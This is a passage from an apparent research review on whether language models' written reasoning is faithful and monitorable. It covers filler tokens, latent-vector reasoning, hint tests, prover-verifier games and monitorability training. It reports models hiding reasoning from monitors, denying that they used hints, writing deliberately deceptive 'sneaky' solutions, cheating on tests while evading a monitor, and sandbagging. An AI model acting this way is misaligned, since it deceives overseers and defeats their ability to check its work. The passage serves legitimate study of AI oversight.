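Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small transformer, with 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because the digits in each position add up to 10, which leaves zero when the carry is dropped. Half of the training examples gave the sums of all the pairs before the answer, and the other half had dots in place of those sums.

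The model scored 100% on puzzles with 12 numbers, whether it wrote out the sums or only filler dots. A model that answered immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through its training data. The dots took up about as many tokens as the sums, so the unreadable version matched the readable one with about the same amount of computation. On a second synthetic task, the scores were 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither, so filler gave about nine tenths of the improvement that written steps did.

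But dots can't replace every kind of reasoning. Unlike a written step, a dot contains no result for the model to reuse, so dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. That is enough for adding many pairs of numbers, but it shouldn't help with the earlier cup problem, where each swap depends on the one before.

The model also had trouble learning to use the dots. When trained on dots alone, it did no better than when it answered immediately. Training on written solutions didn't teach it to use the dots either if later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. The dots became useful only when the training data also contained written steps that the model could carry out in parallel. Pfau and colleagues noted that two commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

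Some larger models now benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models with 671 billion and one trillion parameters. They put filler (dots, counting sequences or the alphabet) between a question and its answer. On short chains of equations that require four operations in a row, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on questions that require recalling two facts and adding them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. There, DeepSeek V3 rose from 21% to 24% and Kimi K2 from 27% to 36%. These gains are relative to answering immediately, so they don't show how much of the benefit of written reasoning a model could get from filler alone.

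Brauer and colleagues could also partly read the hidden reasoning. They translated the models' internal states at the filler positions into likely words and numbers, then used another language model to infer what the first had computed. This recovered the intermediate values 82 to 94% of the time on questions the models answered correctly. An auditor with access to a model's internal states can therefore sometimes check reasoning that the text doesn't show. But these questions had simple intermediate values, such as a number or a city, and the models were not trying to hide anything.

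### Search logs from the wrong maze

Dots are meaningless, but a model might also benefit from text that looks like reasoning and is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving a route, a model wrote a log in the format of A-star, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares it considered and the length of the path to each one. The format follows strict rules, so a program could check every line.

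A second set of models trained on shuffled logs, where each maze kept its correct route but came with the log of a different maze. On mazes of the kind used in training, models trained only on routes solved 10.0%, models trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and models trained with shuffled logs solved 83.3%. On a second kind of maze, the shuffled-log models solved 89.1% and the correct-log models 56.2%. None of the logs that the shuffled-log models wrote was valid for its maze. Both sets of training logs had the same total length, so models trained on the unreliable text did as well or better with about the same amount of training compute.

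Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct routes, made some models' logs less reliable. On the second kind of maze, the model trained on correct logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first kind, the model trained on shuffled logs reached 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct ones.

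One possible explanation is that models trained on shuffled logs learned to ignore the logs' content and used the thousands of tokens much as other models use filler dots. A model that relies on its log can produce a wrong answer after a single error in it. This explanation would also fit the finding that accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled a small share of the logs and recovered as the share grew, since a model trained on both kinds can't determine whether to rely on its log.

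It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary chatbots. The models learned only from mazes, and a search log is very different from an explanation in English. The researchers also fine-tuned a general language model with 8 billion parameters on the mazes and got largely similar results, but the task was still artificial. They concluded that reasoning text can help a model even if it means nothing to a reader, though they allowed that it may sometimes be meaningful.

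### Reasoning in internal vectors

A transformer normally turns its last internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, into a single token and then takes that token as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a method that trains a model to skip the token and take the vector itself as input. GPT-2 trained this way scored 34.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, compared with 42.9% for a version that wrote out its steps and 16.5% for one that answered directly. The Coconut version also did less computation than the one that wrote out its steps, using about 8 tokens or vectors per problem instead of 25 tokens.

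On ProsQA, a logic puzzle about made-up categories, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. The vectors contributed little to this gain. When the researchers replaced them with identical pause tokens, the model scored 96.6%, and with nothing in their place it scored 95.5%. All three versions shared a training schedule that began with written solutions and removed the steps one at a time, which seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. Without this schedule, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, no better than answering directly. Readable text therefore helped during training even though the finished model didn't write any.

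A model can also reason without writing by running the same layers repeatedly before each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does this. When Huginn also wrote out its steps, it solved 42% of GSM8K problems with 32 loops and none with one. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that without written steps, going from 4 loops to 32 raised Huginn's accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, and more loops didn't help. With written steps, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. The written version did more computation in total, because it looped for every token, but extra loops alone couldn't replace the text.

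More recent methods have nearly closed this gap on the same problems. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) describes LOTUS, which gives a model 150 blank positions and has it revise them six times before answering. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes FLaRe, which compresses written solutions into eight vectors and trains a model to produce such vectors from random noise. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. The last column gives the share of the gain from written steps that the model kept when it reasoned in vectors.

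| Method | Model | Direct answers | Written steps | Vectors | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GPT-2 | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 67% |
| FLaRe | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 35.0% | 62.5% | 59.1% | 88% |
| FLaRe | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 39.2% | 72.4% | 65.2% | 78% |
| LOTUS | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8% | 58.4% | 57.3% | 96% |
| LOTUS | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 95% |

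The larger LOTUS model averaged 63.9% accuracy on three other sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. *Latent Thought Flow* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and also reports higher accuracy than written reasoning.

These methods save time more than computation, though they are often described as more efficient. LOTUS cut the larger model's thinking time from 339 to 133 milliseconds, because a chip can process all 150 positions at once. But it revises them six times, which takes 900 single-position passes through the model. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a written solution in the same compact notation took about 25 tokens. By this rough count, LOTUS did more than thirty times as much computation as written reasoning to get almost the same score. At equal computation, written steps would probably still score higher on these problems.

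LOTUS also learned from written solutions, since it had to predict the matching solution token at each blank position. When Fan and colleagues removed this requirement and trained the larger model on answers alone, it scored 63.3%. Extra internal computation was therefore enough to gain 25 of the 33 points that written steps add, although the underlying model had already learned from large amounts of human text. Matching the written steps added another 7 points and made the vectors partly readable. When the vectors were translated back into tokens, they gave the right token of the reference solution 71% of the time.

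No model in the table has more than 3 billion parameters, and nearly all GSM8K problems need six steps or fewer. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and none of these experiments shows that vectors could replace a chain of thought that long.

### Does the answer follow the text?

A more direct way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to change the reasoning and see if the answer changes. Ouali and colleagues changed one number in a word problem, had the model reason about the altered version, and inserted that reasoning into the original problem. With written steps, the model gave the answer to the altered problem 97% of the time. With reasoning in vectors, FLaRe did so 37 to 40% of the time and Coconut 7%. The difference arose partly because the models often reasoned wrongly about the altered problems. Among problems where FLaRe had answered both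 versions correctly, it gave the altered problem's answer 76 to 91% of the time.

On arithmetic, the written steps strongly affect the answer, the opposite of the result with the shuffled maze logs. The test may exaggerate how much reasoning the model takes from the text, because the last written step usually contains the answer and the model may only copy it. Coconut's 7% suggests that its answers depend very little on the vectors it produces.

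Researchers have run similar tests on ordinary language models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or rewording it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the chain of reasoning is built.

The best-known tests of faithfulness change the question rather than the reasoning text. The researcher adds a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for modern language models in 2023. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), hints significantly shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. It adds that some later reasoning models used the hints while writing that they saw none in the question.

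*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) measured how often models described a hint's influence on their answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59% of the cases where the hint had affected its answer, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model in 7%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) found lower rates for reasoning models. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary of that study, models' rate of mentioning the hints they had used was often below 20%, but much higher in some settings. The rate evidently depends a lot on the hint and the model.

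*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that contradict each other, but defends it with different arguments. Models trained to reason did better on this test too, but were still not entirely faithful.

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have used the steps it wrote. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization* (2025) makes this objection. For instance, a hint might lead a model to try option B first, but the model might then choose B because of the calculation it wrote. The text would be incomplete, but a reader could still check the calculation.

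The choice of questions also limits what hint tests can show about performance. Sprague and colleagues found almost no benefit from reasoning on MMLU questions without equations. Since the reasoning text added little to accuracy on these questions, it is not surprising that it often left out the real cause of the answer. Low mention rates there are a serious problem for anyone who relies on the explanation, but they reveal little about the large gains in mathematics.

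### When a task needs written working memory

Some safety researchers think that hard tasks force a model to make its reasoning visible. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a transformer's layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) attributes this argument to Emmons and colleagues, who held that models struggle to evade a monitor on such tasks without significant help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to preserve it.

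The argument also explains why hint tests can give such poor results. Copying a suggested answer takes no working memory, so the model can do it without writing about it. A plan with many dependent steps would be much harder to leave out of the reasoning text.

Several of the experiments support the idea that models rely on their written steps. Filler tokens matched written steps only on problems that a model could solve in parallel. In the Coconut study, pause tokens did as well as vectors on ProsQA. On GSM8K they scored 24.1%, and the gain was less than a third of the gain from written steps, although there were also fewer pause tokens than written ones. Huginn lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K when it couldn't write out its steps. In the test with altered word problems, the model almost always followed the written steps.

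The mazes are the main counterexample. Finding a route seems to require a long search, yet models solved nearly every maze of one kind while writing logs that a reader would judge wrong. Valmeekam and colleagues cite this result in reply to Korbak and colleagues, and recommend checking a model's final answers with an independent verifier instead of relying on its reasoning. This is easy for a maze, because a program can follow the route, but much harder when the concern is the model's intentions, which a correct answer doesn't reveal.

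Which tasks count as hard also changes as models improve. DeepSeek V3 could often do four operations in a row with only filler in place of written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts. A monitor could therefore miss reasoning that an older model would have had to write down.

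Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, it may not need to use plain English. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between the computational state that reasoning tokens carry from one step to the next and the meaning a reader finds in them. Reinforcement learning that rewards only answers doesn't penalize departures from ordinary language, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to mix languages under such training.

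The argument from working memory also assumes an ordinary transformer. A looped model can take more steps in sequence without writing anything, and LOTUS shows that this can work on short arithmetic problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists a move to such models as one way developers could lose readable reasoning. These models respond faster, which gives companies a commercial reason to try them even if they need more computation and are slightly less accurate.

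## Experiments that train models to be easier to check

A few research groups have made ease of checking part of the training goal, whereas most of the methods described so far improve it only as a by-product, if at all. These groups rewarded models for reasoning that someone else could verify, follow or use to predict the output, and measured how this affected accuracy.

### The prover-verifier game

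Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a strong model, the *prover*, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the *verifier*, could judge correctly. The verifier stands in for a person supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier's pretraining used only about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The problems came from GSM8K and a set of 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT wrote.

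The researchers defined checkability by two conditions. *Completeness* means the prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from an equally capable prover trained to fool it. A verifier trained only on honest mistakes may accept any solution that looks tidy, so the training also includes deliberately deceptive ones.

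In each round of training, the verifier first sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher. Then reinforcement learning trains the prover to write solutions that convince the verifier. The prover is randomly assigned either a helpful role, in which its solution should be correct, or a "sneaky" role, in which its answer should be wrong. The next round's verifier also trains on these solutions, so old tricks stop working and the prover has to find new ones.

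The prover's reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for that problem and role. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect.

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| 2 above average | 2 | −2 |
| 0.5 above average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

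This reward prioritizes convincing the verifier over being correct. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores slightly below average gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for an incorrect solution that scores 0.5 above average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training was less effective with an alternative that put correctness first. They suspected that, with the alternative, helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without detecting mistakes. The choice of reward may explain some of the prover's loss of accuracy.

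The deception became subtler over time. In an early round, an incorrect solution to a question about unsold lemonade included speculation about the seller's relatives. In a later round, the only error in a solution about painting an apartment was that 1,150 divided by 400 was given as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons of paint to buy from three to four.

### What the human trials found

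To test whether these solutions were also easier for people to check, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. The contractors saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and weren't told whether their judgments were right. The trial produced about 16,000 judgments, and the researchers dropped four contractors who did no better than chance.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model only to get the right answer. The model's solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones. In the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions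 faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as on the starting model's solutions.

However, the game produced a less accurate model than training on right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues plotted their results without stating the numbers, but *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the game and 80% for the answers-only training. A loss like this is called a *legibility tax*. OpenAI reported that the game achieved half the improvement of the answers-only training, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. The game therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points over the starting model without reducing legibility.

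That comparison may overstate the tax. An earlier version of the answers-only model would have been less accurate but more legible, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that they could have stopped training there. The experiment doesn't show which method is more accurate at equal legibility. The time limit also penalizes long solutions, since a contractor may run out of time on one that would be clear on a slower reading. The trial also left out roughly a third of the problems, on which a model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so it mainly tested problems the model sometimes got wrong.

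The results also depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with repetition. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers had not fully tuned the training for these sizes, so better settings might have helped.

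The researchers also tried removing the roles and rewarding the prover only for high scores, much as RLHF does. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but a small pilot trial with design flaws found no significant improvement in people's judgments. This is weak evidence, but it fits Wen and colleagues' earlier finding that RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to spot.

### A separate translator

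The prover in this game has to solve the problem in the same text it presents for checking. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer by whatever method works best and a second model could then explain it, perhaps with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kim and Lee tested this idea. They trained a *solver* on correct answers, then left it unchanged. Next, they trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solutions, using a game much like the original one. In its honest role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a small verifier. In its sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

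The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 grade-school problems right and the translator 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the original game scored 22.3%.

All three started from Llama-2-7B, a small chat model from 2023 that scored 9.6% before training. The 35-point gap between the solver and the original game is therefore a poor estimate of the tax for stronger models. Kim and Lee suggest that the original game may have done badly partly because their version didn't let the model reason before writing its proof.

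Accuracy doesn't measure whether the translations were easier to check, because a translator that copied the solver word for word would also score 57.0%. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but ran no human trials. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

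A translation also explains an answer the solver has already found, so it may not be faithful to the solver's reasoning. Someone looking for signs of deception would still have to read that reasoning. And when the solver is wrong, the translator has to justify a wrong answer, although training penalizes the translator if the justification is unusually convincing.

The translation also costs money to generate. If it is as long as the original solution, the system writes twice as much, a tax of roughly 100% by Leike's measure. But a user who only wants the answer can skip the translation, so the cost would apply only when someone intends to check the work.

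### Keeping the reasoning in one language

DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language, mentioned earlier, measures something much simpler, the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this directly to the reward for a right answer.

To measure how the language reward affected performance, the company trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without the reward mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent, left performance on mathematics about the same, and made performance on programming slightly worse. *DeepSeek-R1* shows these results only as curves and gives no numbers for the drop in programming performance.

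Other researchers have found both costs and benefits from restricting the language:

- *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a model that naturally switched between English and Chinese. Forcing it to answer Chinese questions only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH problems by 5.6 points, but raised it on a set of Chinese exam questions.
- In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a language reward raised a small model's accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English, whatever language the user had written in.
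- *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. It also found that R1 still mixed languages despite DeepSeek's reward.
- *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that language mixing significantly reduced reasoning ability.

The best language for reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model and the problem. Requiring a model to reason in the user's language will lower accuracy when the model reasons better in another language, and may raise it when the model would otherwise switch languages for no good reason.

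Reasoning in a single language clearly helps a person who can read only that language, but it may do little for an AI monitor. In one experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the researchers encouraged a model to reason in various languages, and the monitor understood them well.

### Reasoning that another model can finish

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a training method that rewards a model for reasoning that other models can pick up partway through and continue to the same answer. A *speaker* model first reasons to an answer. The researchers cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines, and three *listener* models continue from each point. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the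 speaker's answer, up to nine points.

The reward depends only on whether the listeners agree with the speaker, so reasoning that clearly leads to a wrong answer can earn the full reward. REMUL therefore has a second stage, which trains the speaker on correct final answers without directly training its reasoning text.

The researchers trained two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions and tested them on four other collections of logic and deduction problems. The table gives the averages. A language model scored legibility out of 100, based on how easy the reasoning was to follow.

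| Training | Accuracy, Qwen3 | Accuracy, Phi-4 | Legibility, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.3% | 51.5% | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 49.3% | 94.7 |
| Listener and answer rewards added together | 49.8% | 50.6% | 93.2 |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% | 91.1 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Training on right answers alone produced the highest accuracy and the least legible reasoning, as in the OpenAI study. Models trained with REMUL were more accurate and more legible than the original models, but 1.0 to 1.6 points less accurate than those trained on answers alone. The most reliable evidence of a tax comes from the largest test, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, on which Qwen3 scored 35.7% with REMUL and 38.3% with answers-only training.

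REMUL's improvement over the original models doesn't show that clearer reasoning increased accuracy. Training on the listener reward alone lowered accuracy by two to three points, and accuracy rose only after a second stage trained the models on correct answers. Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't test that stage without the listener reward, so they can't say whether the listeners helped or limited the final result. Training on the sum of the two rewards worked badly, apparently because they conflicted. The listener reward rose more slowly than it did alone, and the answer reward stagnated.

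REMUL improved legibility by only about one point over the original model and three over answers-only training, and no people judged the reasoning. But it also improved scores on tests of faithfulness, including a hint test. It needed little extra computation when answering, since the reasoning became slightly shorter on three of the four collections and the listeners were needed only during training.

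*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used a similar test to compare 12 existing models. It gave two much weaker models unfinished parts of the reasoning from problems that all 12 had solved, and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The more accurate models tended to produce slightly less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, came first. The 12 models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that training for accuracy made their reasoning less helpful, and Kimi's result suggests that a model can do well on both.

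### Reasoning that predicts the output

A monitor may need to predict what a model will do, whether or not the model's answer is correct. *Monitorability* is how well the monitor can do this from what it can observe, such as the chain of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to be more monitorable without using a monitor, an answer key or human labels.

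For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain measures how much it helps to predict its own output:

reward = [ln(probability of the output after this chain) − ln(average probability of that output after all the chains)] / length of the output

Suppose a model writes four chains, and one of them leads to the one-token answer "B". If "B" has a probability of 80% after that chain and 20%, 10% and 10% after the others, the average is 30% and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If "B" had a probability of 80% after every chain, the reward would be zero, because the chain would add no information about the answer beyond what was in the prompt.

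The training also gives the same reward to every chain in the most informative quarter, so the model gains most by improving the less informative ones. It penalizes the model if a given chain leads to different outputs than it did before training. This discourages the model from giving old words new, private meanings.

The earlier paper on information theory, by some of the same researchers, shows why such a penalty might be needed. The researchers rewarded a small model for solving equations, for making a monitor reject its reasoning, and for reasoning that predicted its answers. In one run, the model's reasoning became a kind of code that strongly predicted its answers and earned a high reward, but the monitor couldn't interpret it and the model's accuracy fell sharply. In another run, the model stopped writing reasoning to fool the monitor, wrote out nearly every step, and solved almost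 all the equations.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* also tests whether the reward causes an alignment tax when there is no pressure to fool a monitor. On short programming problems, the reward sometimes reduced the share of correct programs, but careful tuning removed most of this drop.

In the later study, Anwar and colleagues applied the new method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and to a copy they had first trained to write shorter reasoning. Shorter reasoning takes less compute but leaves out steps a monitor may need. The mild and strong versions below differ in how much the outputs after a given chain of reasoning could change. The AIME results cover 60 problems from two years of the competition.

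| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro median tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.6% | 258 | 77.9% | 2,646 |
| Original, mild training | 78.6% | 272 | 78.3% | 2,816 |
| Original, strong training | 79.0% | 347 | 80.8% | 3,331 |
| Shortened | 75.5% | 89 | 58.8% | 1,255 |
| Shortened, strong training | 76.7% | 119 | 64.2% | 1,637 |

Accuracy stayed level or rose in every case, which looks like a negative alignment tax. But the reasoning also grew longer. After strong training, the original model used 26% more tokens on the AIME and 34% more on MMLU-Pro. Anwar and colleagues tested nine versions of the model, and versions with longer reasoning always scored higher on the AIME, so the extra length could explain the whole gain. On GPQA, the difficult science questions, strong training made the original model's reasoning 44% longer but lowered accuracy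 slightly, from 50.4% to 49.6%.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the method with training that makes the reasoning equally long without rewarding monitorability. Until then, the results suggest that developers can probably add this training without losing accuracy, but answers may cost more to generate.

Monitorability improved most when the researchers had first reduced it. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On the AIME, strong training raised the original GPT-OSS-120B's score only from 3.87 to 3.88. The score of the version with shortened reasoning rose from 3.63 to 3.69, recovering about a quarter of the drop caused by shortening. Training also helped monitors predict unsafe behavior in a smaller model whose monitorability the researchers hadn't reduced. On one safety test, a monitor's accuracy, averaged over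 safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%.

The largest gain in performance was in a model that had learned to cheat. The researchers had rewarded it for passing two visible tests and avoiding detection by a monitor, and it learned to write programs that passed those tests but failed a hidden one. After the new training, the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%.

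Checkability can improve real performance when the original reward is flawed, as it did here. But the researchers chose the baseline model because it cheated the most of three candidates. A developer who noticed the flaw could instead have rewarded programs for passing all the tests, which might have worked better.

### The measured price

The table compares each method's accuracy with the starting model's and, where researchers tested it, with the harder baseline of training on right answers alone.

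| Method and test | Starting model | Right answers only | Trained to be checkable | Evidence that checking became easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game, GSM8K | About 40% | About 80% | About 60% | Trial with 75 people |
| Translator, GSM8K problems | 9.6% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Sample solutions and a harder-to-fool verifier |
| Language reward, 7-billion-parameter model | No figure | No figure | Similar on mathematics, slightly worse on programming | Share of words in one language |
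| REMUL, Qwen3 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 53.0% | Ratings by a language model |
| REMUL, Phi-4 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 53.0% | Faithfulness tests |
| Monitorability training, MMLU-Pro | 78.6% | Not tested | 79.0% | Ratings by a language model |
| Monitorability training, AIME | 77.9% | Not tested | 80.8% | Ratings by a language model |

None of these methods produced a more accurate model than training on right answers alone, in the studies that reported accuracy for both. The only study that tested how well people could check the answers also found the largest alignment tax, compared with an ordinary version of the same model. The methods with a smaller tax may also have made checking easier, but the evidence is much weaker.

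### Machine-checked proofs

Formal proof is the strictest form of checkable work. A person or a model writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the program is sound and accepts the proof, the stated theorem is true. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

A program that checks formal proofs provides an unusually good training reward. A single faulty step makes the whole proof fail, so checking the result also checks the steps. Because persuasive writing has no effect on the program, nobody has to train a verifier to resist deception. But a formal proof may be perfectly checkable without being very legible, since it can be difficult for a person to follow.

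Formal proofs should be harder for models to write than ordinary ones, at least at first. They have to spell out details that mathematicians normally leave to the reader, and models have far less formal mathematics to learn from than ordinary mathematical writing.

Formal and ordinary-language systems nevertheless did about equally well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems with proofs in ordinary language. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five, with proofs in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, another Lean system, solved four by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. DeepSeekMath-V2, described earlier, later solved five of the problems in ordinary language.

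These results don't compare the two approaches on an equal budget. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI models worked within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours, while Seed-Prover spent days on some problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also didn't publish how much computing power they used. Formal proof could therefore take much more time or computation even when it solves as many problems. But a computer could check the Lean proofs, while expert mathematicians had to grade the ordinary-language proofs.

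## What frontier developers have measured and adopted

The companies that build the most capable models have a practical interest in readable reasoning, because they use AI monitors to read it and flag misbehavior. Some now publish measurements of how well this monitoring works. The measurements cover much larger models than most of the training experiments above, but outsiders usually can't repeat them.

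### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In each one, a language model acts as the monitor and tries to predict something about another model's behavior. There are three types:

- *Intervention* evaluations change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to work out from the chain of thought that the change affected the answer.
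- *Process* evaluations use tasks with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* evaluations use behavior that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that behavior.

The score is the share of cheating that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest work that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

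OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor. The main weak result was on a test called Scruples, where monitors were very poor at detecting reasoning about pleasing the user.

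Two months earlier, Google DeepMind researchers had reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility and *coverage*, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several frontier models scored high on difficult problems. These ratings describe how models reason by default, so they don't show whether a model could hide its reasoning.

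OpenAI also found that follow-up questions can give a monitor more information with fairly little extra computation. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a question, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This helped most when the model's original reasoning was short. Monitors gained less from reading only the model's reply to the follow-up question, so the reasoning contained more useful information than the reply to the user. A developer could limit the extra computation by asking such questions only about suspicious answers.

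To test whether reinforcement learning makes models harder to monitor, OpenAI measured monitorability at several points during two of its large training runs. Monitorability changed little overall and rose in the early stages. One evaluation of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, seemed to show a late drop, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this to chance in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. For each question, the researchers had sampled 30 answers with a hint and 30 without it, and they kept every question on which the hint seemed to have an effect. But a hint that does nothing will seem to have a positive effect about half the time, so the evaluation included questions on which there was no influence for a monitor to find.

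Guan and colleagues therefore used 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint had worked and the rest to score the monitor. From about training step 600, fewer than 10% of questions passed the new check, so they stopped reporting a score. The correction removes the evidence of a drop, but this evaluation also can't show that monitorability didn't fall late in training.

### Smaller models that think for longer

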